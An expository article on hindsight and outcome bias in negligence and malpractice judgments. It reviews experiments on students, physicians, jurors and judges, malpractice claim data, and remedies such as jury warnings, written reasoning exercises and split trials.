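# Hindsight bias in negligence and malpractice judgments

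## What hindsight bias is and what negligence law asks

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it to have been more probable or foreseeable than people without that knowledge do. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and what counts as reasonable depends on what that person could have known at the time. Lawyers call this the ex ante view, the view from before the event. Hindsight bias conflicts with this standard because people sue for negligence only after something has gone wrong. The judge, jurors and expert witnesses already know the outcome, so they unavoidably take the ex post view, the view from after the event.

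Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, use a malpractice suit to illustrate the problem. A physician finds nothing on an X-ray. A later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumor, and a second physician, who has seen the later X-ray, testifies that the first should have spotted the tumor on the earlier one. For Roese and Vohs, using the later X-ray to treat the patient is ordinary learning, but error arises when the second physician uses it to judge what the first should have seen before it existed.

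### Fischhoff's experiments

The founding experiments date from 1975 and were part of a doctoral dissertation at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how Israeli students read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know well: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. A foresight group read the passage alone. Four hindsight groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

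In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. In one version of the Gurkha war, the foresight group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students also gave higher probabilities to false endings when they believed them, so they cannot simply have been picking up clues in the passage that pointed to the truth.

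The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought the same fact rather unimportant. Fischhoff called the whole pattern "creeping determinism".

Fischhoff also tested whether people could undo the effect if they tried. He gave 80 more students the endings and told them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but the gap was still 9.2 points. He then asked another 94 students to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not learned the ending, and knowing the ending raised these guesses by 8.7 points. Neither figure was reliably smaller than the original 10.8. Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how knowing an outcome affects their judgment, though he allowed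 that some might notice the effect and be unable to reverse it. Temple Law School's *I’m Not an Eye Doctor, But I’m Here to Help You* includes one court's remark that a jury needed no expert on the subject because the average juror already knows that "hindsight is 20/20", but knowing the proverb does not mean that a juror can correct for the bias.

### Probability, foreseeability and blame

If a patient dies after a risky operation, an observer who knows this may think that death was more probable than it looked beforehand. The observer may also think that the surgeon should have foreseen it. Both are forms of hindsight bias, but they are separate judgments. A surgeon can foresee a one-in-a-hundred complication, and warn the patient about it, even though it is improbable.

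The observer may also think worse of the decision to operate because the patient died, whether or not the death also seems more foreseeable. This is outcome bias, which means rating the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students, who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The students still rated the decision maker's thinking as better when things turned out well. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but a preregistered replication with 692, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found an effect in the same direction.

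Outcome bias may operate separately from hindsight bias. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) reports a survey of 282 people in Britain and Germany about the decision to give London the 2012 Games. People rated the decision more highly if they thought the Games were a success and, separately, if they thought success had been foreseeable. There was no good evidence that thinking the Games a success raised ratings by making success seem more foreseeable. The survey was correlational and concerned a happy event rather than a court case, but it is a reason to doubt that an accurate sense of the odds would free a juror from outcome bias.

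Roese and Vohs also use "foreseeability" differently from negligence law. They mean a person's own feeling that "I knew it would happen". In negligence law, the term refers to whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the harm. An experiment can measure one without measuring the other.

### What a plaintiff must prove

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it, and thereby caused the plaintiff a loss (Abraham, 2013). Hindsight bias mainly affects the judgment about breach. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) point out that courts must judge breach by what the defendant knew before the injury, even though they make that judgment after it. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1943 that courts think of the duty "as though it were imposed before the event".

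Four years later, in a case about a barge that had broken loose with nobody aboard, Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is enough. Call the cost of a precaution B, the probability of the harm P, and the size of the loss L. Under the Hand formula, leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

If a precaution costs $100,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $1 million, the formula requires it only when the yearly risk of that loss exceeds 10%. At a 9% risk, the expected loss is $90,000 and the defendant may reasonably go without the precaution, but at 11% the expected loss is $110,000 and going without it is negligent.

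Jurors seldom do this arithmetic, and judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done. But under the formula, a small change in the estimated probability can change the answer in a close case. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the foresight group gave the least likely outcome a probability of 6.3%, while students who believed it had happened gave it 12.3%. An increase of that size would change our defendant from not negligent to negligent.

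Malpractice law usually applies a different standard. A court asks whether the physician used the skill and knowledge normal among members of the profession in good standing, and expert witnesses tell the jury what is normal. No one has to mention a probability, but hindsight can still influence the experts, as it did with the second physician and the X-ray.

### When learning from an outcome is rational

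A careful juror should sometimes revise a probability after an accident, just as someone who sees a die land on six ten times in a row should begin to suspect that the die is loaded.

Suppose the $100,000 precaution guards against the failure of a machine. The machine's true yearly risk of failure is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. Before any accident, the best estimate is the average, 8%. The expected loss is $80,000, so the Hand formula does not require the precaution.

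Now the machine fails within a year. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted what happened:

P(14% risk, given a failure) = (0.5 × 0.14) / (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.875.

The higher figure is now 87.5% likely, so the new estimate of the yearly risk is 0.875 × 14% + 0.125 × 2%, or 12.5%. The expected loss has risen to $125,000, so an owner who goes without the precaution next year will be negligent.

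This calculation is unbiased, and the new estimate of 12.5% is sound. But the best available estimate when the defendant had to decide was 8%, and negligence must be judged by that figure. A juror who uses 12.5% instead condemns a defendant who did nothing wrong.

### Outcomes as evidence

That verdict assumes that the defendant knew only the 8% figure. But the defendant may have built the machine, tested it for months, and found out which of the two figures was correct. The jury doesn't know what the tests showed, and the defendant has good reason not to say. The jury should have thought it 50% likely before the accident that the defendant knew of a 14% risk, and should think it 87.5% likely afterward. The accident is therefore evidence of what the defendant knew at the time, which is what the jury has to decide.

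Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, calls this kind of inference the "rational twin" of hindsight bias. It holds only if the defendant was in a position to know about the danger, because otherwise the accident is not evidence of the defendant's state of mind. The defendant must also now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything learned from that position, because a court that can establish the defendant's knowledge by other means does not need the accident as a proxy. A manufacturer in a product liability suit will often meet both conditions.

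*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) extends the point from what defendants knew to what they did. Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. If 100 good decisions produce 25 bad outcomes and 100 bad decisions produce 75, then 75 of the 100 bad outcomes come from bad decisions. A juror who initially thought a decision was 50% likely to be bad should therefore raise that estimate to 75% after learning that it turned out badly.

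The strength of the inference depends on these rates, which nobody knows in real cases. A careful surgical team will almost never leave a sponge in a patient's abdomen, so a forgotten sponge is strong evidence of carelessness. Patients die of heart attacks after both careful and careless surgery, so such a death is much weaker evidence. Courts already accept the inference when it is strong, under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from negligence.

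Wittlin's argument does not extend to cases where the facts are settled and the only question left is what standard to apply. For example, a father bets half of the money he holds for his children on black at roulette. Everyone knows the chance of losing was 52.6%, so whether he won has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. A juror who lets the outcome count in such a case shows outcome bias.

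Wittlin argues that jurors can learn something from the plaintiff's harm, even though every negligence plaintiff has suffered harm and it therefore can't distinguish the good claims from the bad. Drivers who hit another car while changing lanes, for example, are much more likely to have been careless than drivers who change lanes in general. Judge Richard Posner and the law professor Edward Cheng would instead have jurors begin every civil case at even odds, as a matter of fairness. If even odds are already generous to the plaintiff because the case involves an injury, a juror who starts there and then adds something for the injury has counted it twice. Accuracy is also not the only thing at stake. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* stresses that admitting evidence can distort people's incentives to take care even when the evidence is informative.

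The most ambitious defense comes from philosophy. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden argues that an outcome can be informative even to someone who holds all the evidence the defendant had, because people are often unsure what their evidence supports. His example is a researcher who has forgotten part of a statistical formula and is left with two ways to do a calculation, one giving an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other 0.1%. If the person then gets cancer, the researcher should suspect that the first way was right. A juror hearing technical testimony may be in a similar position. Hedden calls his defense partial and accepts that people may revise their views by more than the outcome warrants. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, replies that psychologists often recognize these points already and design their studies to account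 for them.

### Reading the experiments

A gap between a hindsight group and a foresight group is therefore an error only if the outcome gave participants no information relevant to the legal question. Fischhoff's first experiment does not quite meet this condition by itself. As he conceded, there is no agreed way to assign a correct probability to a unique war, and some of the shift might be legitimate learning.

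Fischhoff's follow-up experiments are harder to explain away, because they asked participants what people who didn't know the outcome would say. Sanchirico agrees that it is irrational to raise one's estimate of one's own earlier view. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* disputes even this, arguing that people who are unsure what they thought, and who trust their own judgment, should take an outcome as a sign that they half expected it. That may be right, but the argument would have to justify a shift almost as large as the one Fischhoff found when he didn't tell participants to ignore the outcome.

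Experiments on negligence ask about another person, so they are more open to the objection that participants may suppose the defendant knew things the written summary left out. Sanchirico raises this objection against the flood study, where the defendant was a city that had been operating the bridge. He also raises it against Baron and Hershey, because students who read a physician's statistics might still imagine that the physician knew more about the particular patient.

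He also sketches an experiment that would separate the bias from legitimate adjustment to new evidence. Two urns hold 100 balls each, one with 75 red and 25 black, the other the reverse. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, shows one ball to a group of insiders, and puts it back. Everyone then watches a second draw from the same urn, and the ball is red. The experimenter asks the outsiders how likely it is that the insiders also saw a red ball. The correct answer was 50% before the public draw and is 62.5% after it. An outsider who says 80% has made a legitimate adjustment of 12.5 points and an error of 17.5.

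A story about a flood or a missed tumor doesn't include numbers like these, so researchers must try to keep participants from drawing legitimate inferences from the outcome, by giving them everything the defendant knew and making sure they believe it. Even if a study did isolate hindsight bias, removing the bias might make jurors' verdicts less accurate. Sanchirico points out that jurors may infer too little from an accident about a well-informed defendant. If they do, hindsight bias could be partly offsetting that error.

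## What experiments and real claims show about physicians, jurors and judges

Malpractice courts rely on physicians to say what a competent colleague would have noticed. Arkes and colleagues (1981) tested whether physicians can ignore an answer they already know. They gave 75 physicians the case of a 37-year-old bartender whose left knee had become painful, hot and swollen, followed a few days later by his left wrist and right knee. A foresight group of 15 assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible diagnoses. Four other groups did the same after reading which diagnosis was correct, with a different diagnosis given to each group.

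The foresight group assigned a 44% probability to Reiter's syndrome, a form of arthritis set off by an infection elsewhere in the body, and 29% to gout. Physicians who had read that one of these was correct showed no bias. Bias appeared only among physicians who had read that the correct diagnosis was one of the two the foresight group thought least likely, hepatitis or an arthritis that follows a streptococcal infection. They were two to three times as likely as the foresight group to favor that diagnosis.

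The physicians in this experiment judged only the diagnosis, not whether a colleague who missed the hepatitis had been careless. But the result is worrying for malpractice defendants, because a missed diagnosis is often one that seemed unlikely at the time.

Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) tested for hindsight bias at four hospital teaching conferences, where 160 physicians and trainees heard a difficult case before learning the diagnosis. Half the audience rated the probability of five possible diagnoses before the correct one was announced. The other half rated them afterward, giving the probabilities they thought they would have given beforehand. Only 30% of those who gave their ratings before the announcement ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with 50% of those who gave them afterward. Less experienced physicians showed the bias throughout, while more experienced ones showed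 it only on the easier cases.

The wording of Dawson's question matters. Millan, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of hindsight bias on the diagnosis of perioperative events*, found similar shifts among 113 anesthesia providers, but they asked how probable it was that each diagnosis had caused the patient's problem. A provider who has just read the correct diagnosis has good reason to give it a high probability, so the shift may not be an error.

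### Physicians rating other physicians' care

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anesthesiologists to do almost exactly what an expert witness does, which is to judge whether care was acceptable. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. The anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care by their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

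The severity of the injury affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. These shifts are outcome bias, but the reviewers didn't estimate how foreseeable the injuries were, so the study can't show whether hindsight bias contributed.

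van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found the same thing among 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands. Each supervisor read six cases in which a trainee had failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. In one, the trainee gave antibiotics for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. Half the cases ended with the patient recovering and half with the patient coming to harm. On a ten-point scale, the trainees' average score was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. The lowest passing grade in the Netherlands is 6, so the same mistake passed on average when the patient was lucky and failed when the patient was not.

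About 97% of the supervisors' written comments concerned the trainee's diagnostic process, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. The severity of an expert report can therefore depend on what happened to the patient even if the report discusses only the physician's reasoning.

Because every case in these two studies had an outcome, neither can say how physicians would have rated the care without one. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added that comparison. They sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency specialists, and randomly supplied a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The physicians rated the care and also estimated the probability of a bad outcome, so the study could detect both biases. Three of the cases showed a clear effect:

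| Case | Care rated adequate: no outcome | Care rated adequate: bad outcome | Estimated risk: no outcome | Estimated risk: bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 84% | 44% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | 31% | 9% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | 8% | 5% | 49.2% | 62.2% |

The fourth case, a headache treated with excellent care, showed neither bias. A good outcome could also make poor care look better. In the chest pain case, where care was poor, 8% of physicians called it adequate when they read no outcome, but 24% did when they read that the patient recovered. Plaum and colleagues, unlike Dawson, found that experience made no difference. Only one of their participants had ever served as an expert for a disciplinary committee, so the study provides little evidence about people who regularly judge colleagues.

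### The drawbridge trial

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports the experiment closest to an actual negligence verdict. In it, 76 Stanford undergraduates each listened to one of three half-hour recordings with slides of the speakers.

In the foresight version, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge, and a planning committee must decide whether to pay an operator to stay through the winter, when the river is usually frozen and carries no boats. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river beneath it. In the hindsight version, the city has decided against an operator. During the first winter, a barge breaks loose and lodges under the bridge with the ice. The river floods a bakery, which sues.

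The same actors gave nearly the same testimony in both versions, and the evidence about the risk was mixed. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector claimed that four or five had done so in 40 years but couldn't recall a particular occasion.

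The recording gave the cost of the operator as $100,000 a year and the cost of a flood as $1 million. Participants then heard instructions to apply the Hand formula's threshold, a 10% yearly risk of a flood. Hindsight participants also heard instructions to judge the risk by what was known when the city made its decision.

In foresight, 6 of 25 participants (24%) would have hired the operator. In hindsight, 15 of 26 (57.7%) found the city liable for not doing so. In a third version, the judge also reminded participants that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out, and the city's lawyer made a similar appeal. In this group, 14 of 25 (56%) found the city liable.

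Most people in the hindsight group faulted a choice that three quarters of the foresight group would have made. The groups were small, so the size of this 34-point gap is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 8 to 59 points. The effect of the judge's warning is even less certain. The data are compatible with anything from a 29-point drop in findings of liability to a 25-point rise.

Kamin and Rachlinski raise several other doubts about their own study. Their participants were students, though earlier research on police searches had found similar hindsight effects in students and in adults called for jury service. Participants decided alone, whereas a jury would have deliberated. They also weren't told that a plaintiff has the burden of proof. A juror who can't decide whether the risk was above or below 10% should find for the city, so leaving out this instruction may have inflated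 the number who found it liable.

A more basic problem is that the two main groups had different tasks, since a planning committee tries to estimate a risk while a trial invites people to assign blame. The students in the trial version may have thought a flood no more likely than the others did, but felt that someone should compensate the bakery. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the hindsight participants also gave higher estimates of the yearly risk, which suggests that they did see the flood as more likely.

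But those estimates are weak evidence, because the 10% threshold seems to have shaped them. Fourteen participants answered 5% and eleven answered 15%. Among those who sided against the city's choice, the average estimate was 15.9% in foresight and 17.8% in hindsight. Among those who sided with it, the averages were 7.0% and 6.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants may have decided whether the city was at fault and then picked a number on the matching side of 10%. The verdicts show that knowing about the flood changed what people decided, but the experiment can't establish that a changed sense of the risk was the reason.

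On the questionnaire, participants also estimated the probability of a preventable flood "in any year". A flood in the bridge's first winter is a legitimate reason to raise that estimate. The instruction to use only earlier information should have kept the flood from influencing the verdict, but some participants may have answered the probability question as written and taken the flood into account.

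Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the foresight group may have underestimated a danger that hadn't yet materialized. But courts are supposed to judge defendants by what seemed reasonable beforehand, and a city that shared the foresight group's view would still lose most of the time.

### Larger samples and other cases

The general finding is supported by later work, including Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, which reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first, a farmer houses strawberry pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She expects no flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" kills a worker and two children. People who read the fatal version thought a flood had been more probable, and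 agreed more strongly that the farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk.

These experiments also address the doubt that the drawbridge study left open. In a statistical analysis, most of the extra blame after a flood came from the belief that the farmer had less reason to feel safe, and from the judgment of negligence that followed. But perceived risk and negligence accounted for only about a third of the extra punishment people wanted, so correcting jurors' estimates of the risk might reduce blame much more than the desire to punish.

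When the same participants judged both endings, the outcome had much less effect. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence that the original difference was a bias, since people largely stop judging identical conduct differently once they can see that they are doing so.

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, tested citizens eligible for jury service on a case about punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the plaintiff. Some participants watched a video and decided whether a railroad should obey an order to stop using a hazardous stretch of track. Others learned that an accident had happened and decided whether the railroad was liable. Judgments made in foresight and in hindsight differed sharply on nearly every measure. Hindsight affected liability judgments slightly less among participants who took the role of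 jurors than among those who gave a personal opinion as citizens.

The size of the loss had no effect, even though it was $240,000 for some participants and $24 million for others. Caplan's anesthesiologists, however, reacted strongly to severity. Permanent injury to a patient may matter to people in a way that a larger sum of money does not. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, reports that research on severity is inconsistent, although most studies find that people assign more fault when injuries are worse.

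Estimates of the size of hindsight bias vary. Peters cites Rachlinski's estimate, based on a review of the research, that it raises the perceived probability of an event by 15 percent. In Plaum's four cases, the increase ranged from 1.4 to 17.5 percentage points. Verdicts in close cases can shift more than perceived probabilities. In a mock trial by Stallard and Worthington, which Peters also describes, knowing the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29 percent to 57 percent, almost as large an increase as in the drawbridge study.

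### Professional judges

Judges have training and practice that jurors lack, and before 2016 the few studies of judges had given mixed results. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan then gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case and told only some of them the outcome. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent.

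Oeberst and Goeckenjan also found that perceived foreseeability mediated the effect, meaning that the outcome was associated with higher ratings of foreseeability, which were in turn associated with more findings of negligence. This is the pattern one would expect if hindsight bias, rather than anger about the harm, were responsible. The analysis can't prove that foreseeability caused the verdicts, because a judge who had already decided to convict might have rated the harm as foreseeable to match.

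The one exception was that the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether some harm had been foreseeable. Their answers about foreseeability differed only for the specific harm that had occurred. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that judges who were not told the outcome had to guess what "harm" meant, while the others thought of what had happened. If so, little can be concluded from the similar answers, but it is still possible that judges show less hindsight bias when the legal question concerns a broad type of harm.

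These judges were also young, with an average age of 31, and none had more than eight years of trial experience. The study shows that professional training doesn't prevent hindsight bias, but it didn't test whether decades on the bench would reduce it.

### Whether the bias survives a real trial

Peters accepts that hindsight bias exists but argues that it is premature to conclude that courts are unfair to defendants. One of his reasons is that trials differ from experiments, because jurors know that their decision will affect real people, hear more evidence, and must defend their views to one another. People think harder when they expect to justify a decision to an audience whose opinion they don't know.

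Jury deliberation could reduce hindsight bias or increase it. The few studies available to Peters found that discussion in groups of three to five people slightly reduced the bias. But juries usually reach the verdict that most jurors favored at the start, which can magnify a bias that most of them share. Suppose that juries of 12 were drawn from people like Kamin and Rachlinski's participants, and that the side that started with at least seven votes always won. About 60% of the hindsight juries would find the city liable, while only about 1% of the foresight groups would vote to hire the operator. The gap of 34 percentage points between individuals would grow to almost 60 between juries. Real deliberation is less mechanical, but the calculation shows why we can't assume that it protects defendants.

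Peters also points to forces that favor defendants. In a study of Delaware jurors who had heard claims against businesses, four out of five agreed that people are too quick to sue. In another study, defendants won 58% of the malpractice trials that their own insurer's consultants had classified as indefensible. Anesthesiologists who reviewed 12 jury verdicts clearly disagreed with five of them. In four of the five, the jury had cleared a physician whose care the anesthesiologists thought inappropriate.

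Comparisons like these don't show that jurors are too lenient, because an insurer's consultants review a case after the patient has been injured and may have hindsight bias themselves. If physicians judge their colleagues as harshly after a bad outcome as those in Caplan's study did, a jury that is more lenient than the consultants could be more accurate.

Peters's last argument concerns the many injured patients who never sue. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) estimated that negligent care had caused 27,179 injuries in New York, in a period when patients brought 3,570 malpractice claims. That is 7.6 negligent injuries per claim, and victims were even less likely to claim than this ratio suggests, because most of the claims they examined did not involve a negligent injury. Peters argues that because negligent physicians rarely pay for the harm they cause, some excess liability in the cases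 that do reach court may bring the overall incentive to take care closer to the right level, and removing hindsight bias alone could move it further away.

This is a serious argument about incentives, but it does not answer the complaint of a careful physician who loses a case because of hindsight bias. That physician gains nothing when the patients of negligent colleagues don't sue.

### Payments in real malpractice claims

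If outcomes rather than conduct decided malpractice cases, payment should depend on how badly the patient was hurt and hardly at all on negligence. *Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation* (1996) reports roughly this pattern in 51 cases followed for ten years. The plaintiff prevailed in 10 of 24 cases where medical care had caused no injury, in 6 of 13 where it had caused an injury without negligence, and in 5 of 9 where there had been negligence. The severity of the patient's disability predicted payment, but negligence did not. With only nine negligent cases, however, the study could easily have missed an effect of negligence.

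A much larger study, *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), came to a different conclusion. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judged whether a medical error had caused the injury. Patients received payment in 73% of the claims that involved an error and in 28% of those that involved an injury but no error. The share of claims paid rose with the reviewers' confidence that there had been an error, from 19% at the bottom of their scale to 84% at the top. Injuries were about equally severe in claims with and without errors, so severity can't easily explain the difference in payment rates.

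Patients were wrongly denied payment more often than they were wrongly paid. In 16% of all claims, a patient injured by an error received nothing, while in 10% a patient received payment without any error. Plaintiffs won only 9% of the claims without an error that went to a verdict.

These figures make it unlikely that American malpractice law simply pays whoever is hurt, but they can't show how much hindsight bias affects it. The reviewers knew about the injury, and they also knew whether the claim had led to payment, because the researchers couldn't remove that information from the files. Studdert and colleagues told the reviewers to ignore it, but when Fischhoff told his students to ignore an outcome, they couldn't. Some of the agreement between payment and error may therefore come from reviewers who saw an error because they knew an insurer had paid. Reviewers were also judging error,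 which is not the same as legal negligence, and they agreed with each other least about missed diagnoses.

A link between severity and payment would not prove bias either. A worse injury means a larger loss to compensate, which makes the case more attractive to a lawyer and gives the insurer more reason to settle. The claims that reach the files are also an unrepresentative sample of medical mistakes. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, a study of American payments from 1991 to 2025, notes that objects left inside patients are probably overrepresented because fault is easy to establish. Claims files also contain only the judgments of people who knew about the injury, so there is no comparison group that judged the care without knowing the outcome.

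## Attempts to reduce the bias: instructions, split trials and blinded review

A remedy for hindsight bias works if people who know the outcome judge the case as people who don't know it would. Fewer findings of negligence don't prove this, because anything that makes jurors more sympathetic to defendants will have the same effect. In three experiments reported in *Examining moderators of the hindsight bias*, York told some mock jurors to relate the case to themselves. These jurors found the defendant negligent less often, but the gap between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't was no smaller, so the instruction hadn't reduced the bias.

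### Warnings and appeals

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the bias and ask them to resist it. In a 1977 experiment that Peters describes, Fischhoff warned participants that people exaggerate how much they would have known without being told the answer, and asked them to do everything they could to avoid it. The warning had no significant effect. Other researchers offered modest payments for accurate answers, but these didn't reduce the bias either.

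Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, explains why trying harder to ignore an outcome doesn't help. Someone who learns that the British beat the Gurkhas may also conclude that weapons and training matter more in colonial wars than knowledge of the terrain. They keep that belief even when they try to set the result aside, so a British victory still looks likely to them. People who hear about the bias readily agree that others have it, but they think they have already corrected for it in themselves.

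Judges nevertheless warn juries that a bad result does not prove negligence and that physicians do not guarantee good outcomes. In the drawbridge trial, the judge's warning barely changed findings of liability. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, cites a similar failure of warnings in patent law, where mock jurors had to decide whether an invention would have seemed obvious before anyone had made it.

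Conklin suspected that such warnings come too late, after people have absorbed the outcome. He recruited 132 American adults online and gave each of them one of two short cases. In one, a speaker at a political rally urged the crowd to "use any means necessary", and the next day supporters killed two congressmen. In the other, a student in a mask jumped out at his roommate with a fake gun, and the roommate's grandfather had a heart attack. Before reading any facts, half the participants read that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, and that they should try to view the case as someone who didn't know the outcome. On average, they put the likelihood that the defendant's behavior would lead to injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% among participants who hadn't read the warning.

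A drop of 14 points is promising, but every participant knew about the harm, and without a foresight group we can't tell whether 41.9% is unbiased, too high or too low. Participants had also just read that people's estimates tend to be too high, so some may simply have picked a lower number. Conklin didn't give anyone the same prompt after the facts, so we can't tell whether the early timing caused the drop. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge give the first of two warnings after describing the flood but before any witness testified, and it didn't help.

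Forceful wording may matter more than timing. Conklin describes a study by Clarkson and colleagues of a suit against auditors. An instruction that defined hindsight bias and said jurors are prone to it had no effect. A longer version worked, which listed things the auditors could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and added that using them to judge the auditors was "certainly inappropriate and unfair".

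In Stallard and Worthington's mock trial, the defense lawyer warned jurors in her closing argument that the plaintiff wanted them to be a "Monday-morning quarterback", an American term for someone who criticizes a team's decisions after the game. She ended by asking them not to second-guess the defendants. Her argument reduced findings of negligence from 57% to 37%, removing 20 of the 28 percentage points that hindsight had added.

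Rachlinski rejects Stallard and Worthington's result, arguing that they changed the question so that jurors no longer had to estimate how likely the outcome had looked beforehand. York's experiments suggest another reason for doubt, which is that an appeal to fairness from the defense may simply make jurors favor the defendant.

### Writing down reasons

Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart had more success in 1988 with a task they gave to neuropsychologists, who assess how brain disorders affect thinking and behavior. In Peters's description, a foresight group read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses, while a hindsight group also learned which diagnosis was correct. Some participants in each group had to list one piece of evidence from the case history for each diagnosis. Among these participants, knowing the correct diagnosis no longer had a statistically significant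 effect. A small bias may have remained, but judgments had moved toward the foresight level.

Lowe and Reckers tried a similar exercise on members of a jury pool in Phoenix, Arizona, who rated the work of auditors whose client had gone bankrupt. Some had to estimate how likely the company had been to stay solvent and think of another possible outcome. People who didn't know about the bankruptcy gave the auditors an average rating of 4.91, while those who knew and didn't do the exercise gave them 2.97. Those who knew and did the exercise gave them 4.21, which closed almost two thirds of the gap.

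Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the judge's request to imagine other outcomes may have failed because their participants never did so, whereas the successful studies made people state reasons or list facts. To write down a fact in favor of each diagnosis, people have to go back to the record and find facts they had discounted because they didn't fit the outcome.

Imagining other outcomes may make the bias worse if jurors think of ways the accident could have been prevented. In the drawbridge trial, an obvious way to avoid the flood was for the city to hire an operator, which is what the plaintiff argued it should have done. York cites an experiment by Roese and Olson in which thinking of a change that would have prevented an outcome made it seem more predictable, because people became surer they had found its cause. The evidence is mixed, since a study of a civil lawsuit found the opposite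 and one of York's own experiments partly supported that finding. Still, Roese and Olson's result is a reason to ask jurors how the same decision could have turned out well rather than how the accident could have been prevented.

Asking people to explain alternative outcomes can also overcorrect the bias. In Nario and Branscombe's study, the bias disappeared when people explained one alternative, but those who explained several rated the real outcome as less likely than a foresight group did. A court that used the longer exercise would replace an error against defendants with one against plaintiffs.

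The exercise that helped the Phoenix jurors may not help judges, who may need a different method. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, tested two methods on 157 state judges. With one of them, judges who knew about a bad outcome rated the auditors essentially the same as judges who had read no outcome, so hindsight bias in judges can be corrected, at least in an experiment. Conklin reports that asking these judges to consider alternative outcomes made no difference, which implies that the other method worked.

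Rachlinski thinks these exercises are too unlike normal jury procedure for courts to adopt, and Conklin doubts that a court would let a lawyer assign jurors a written task. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest putting the task on a special verdict form, a document with detailed instructions that the jury fills out when it decides the case. It would be easier to have expert witnesses do the exercise, because many of them already write reports. A court could require each expert to list the evidence in the patient's record for every diagnosis the defendant might reasonably have considered, much like what the neuropsychologists did.

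### Split trials

In a bifurcated trial, the jury usually decides liability first and hears evidence about damages only if it finds the defendant liable. Gensler (2000), in *Bifurcation Unbound*, stresses that this saves time in American federal courts, since the first verdict often makes the rest of the trial unnecessary. Bifurcation also keeps jurors from learning how badly the plaintiff was hurt while they decide liability. The severity of an injury should affect only the damages, but Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, reports that mock jurors also used it to decide liability.

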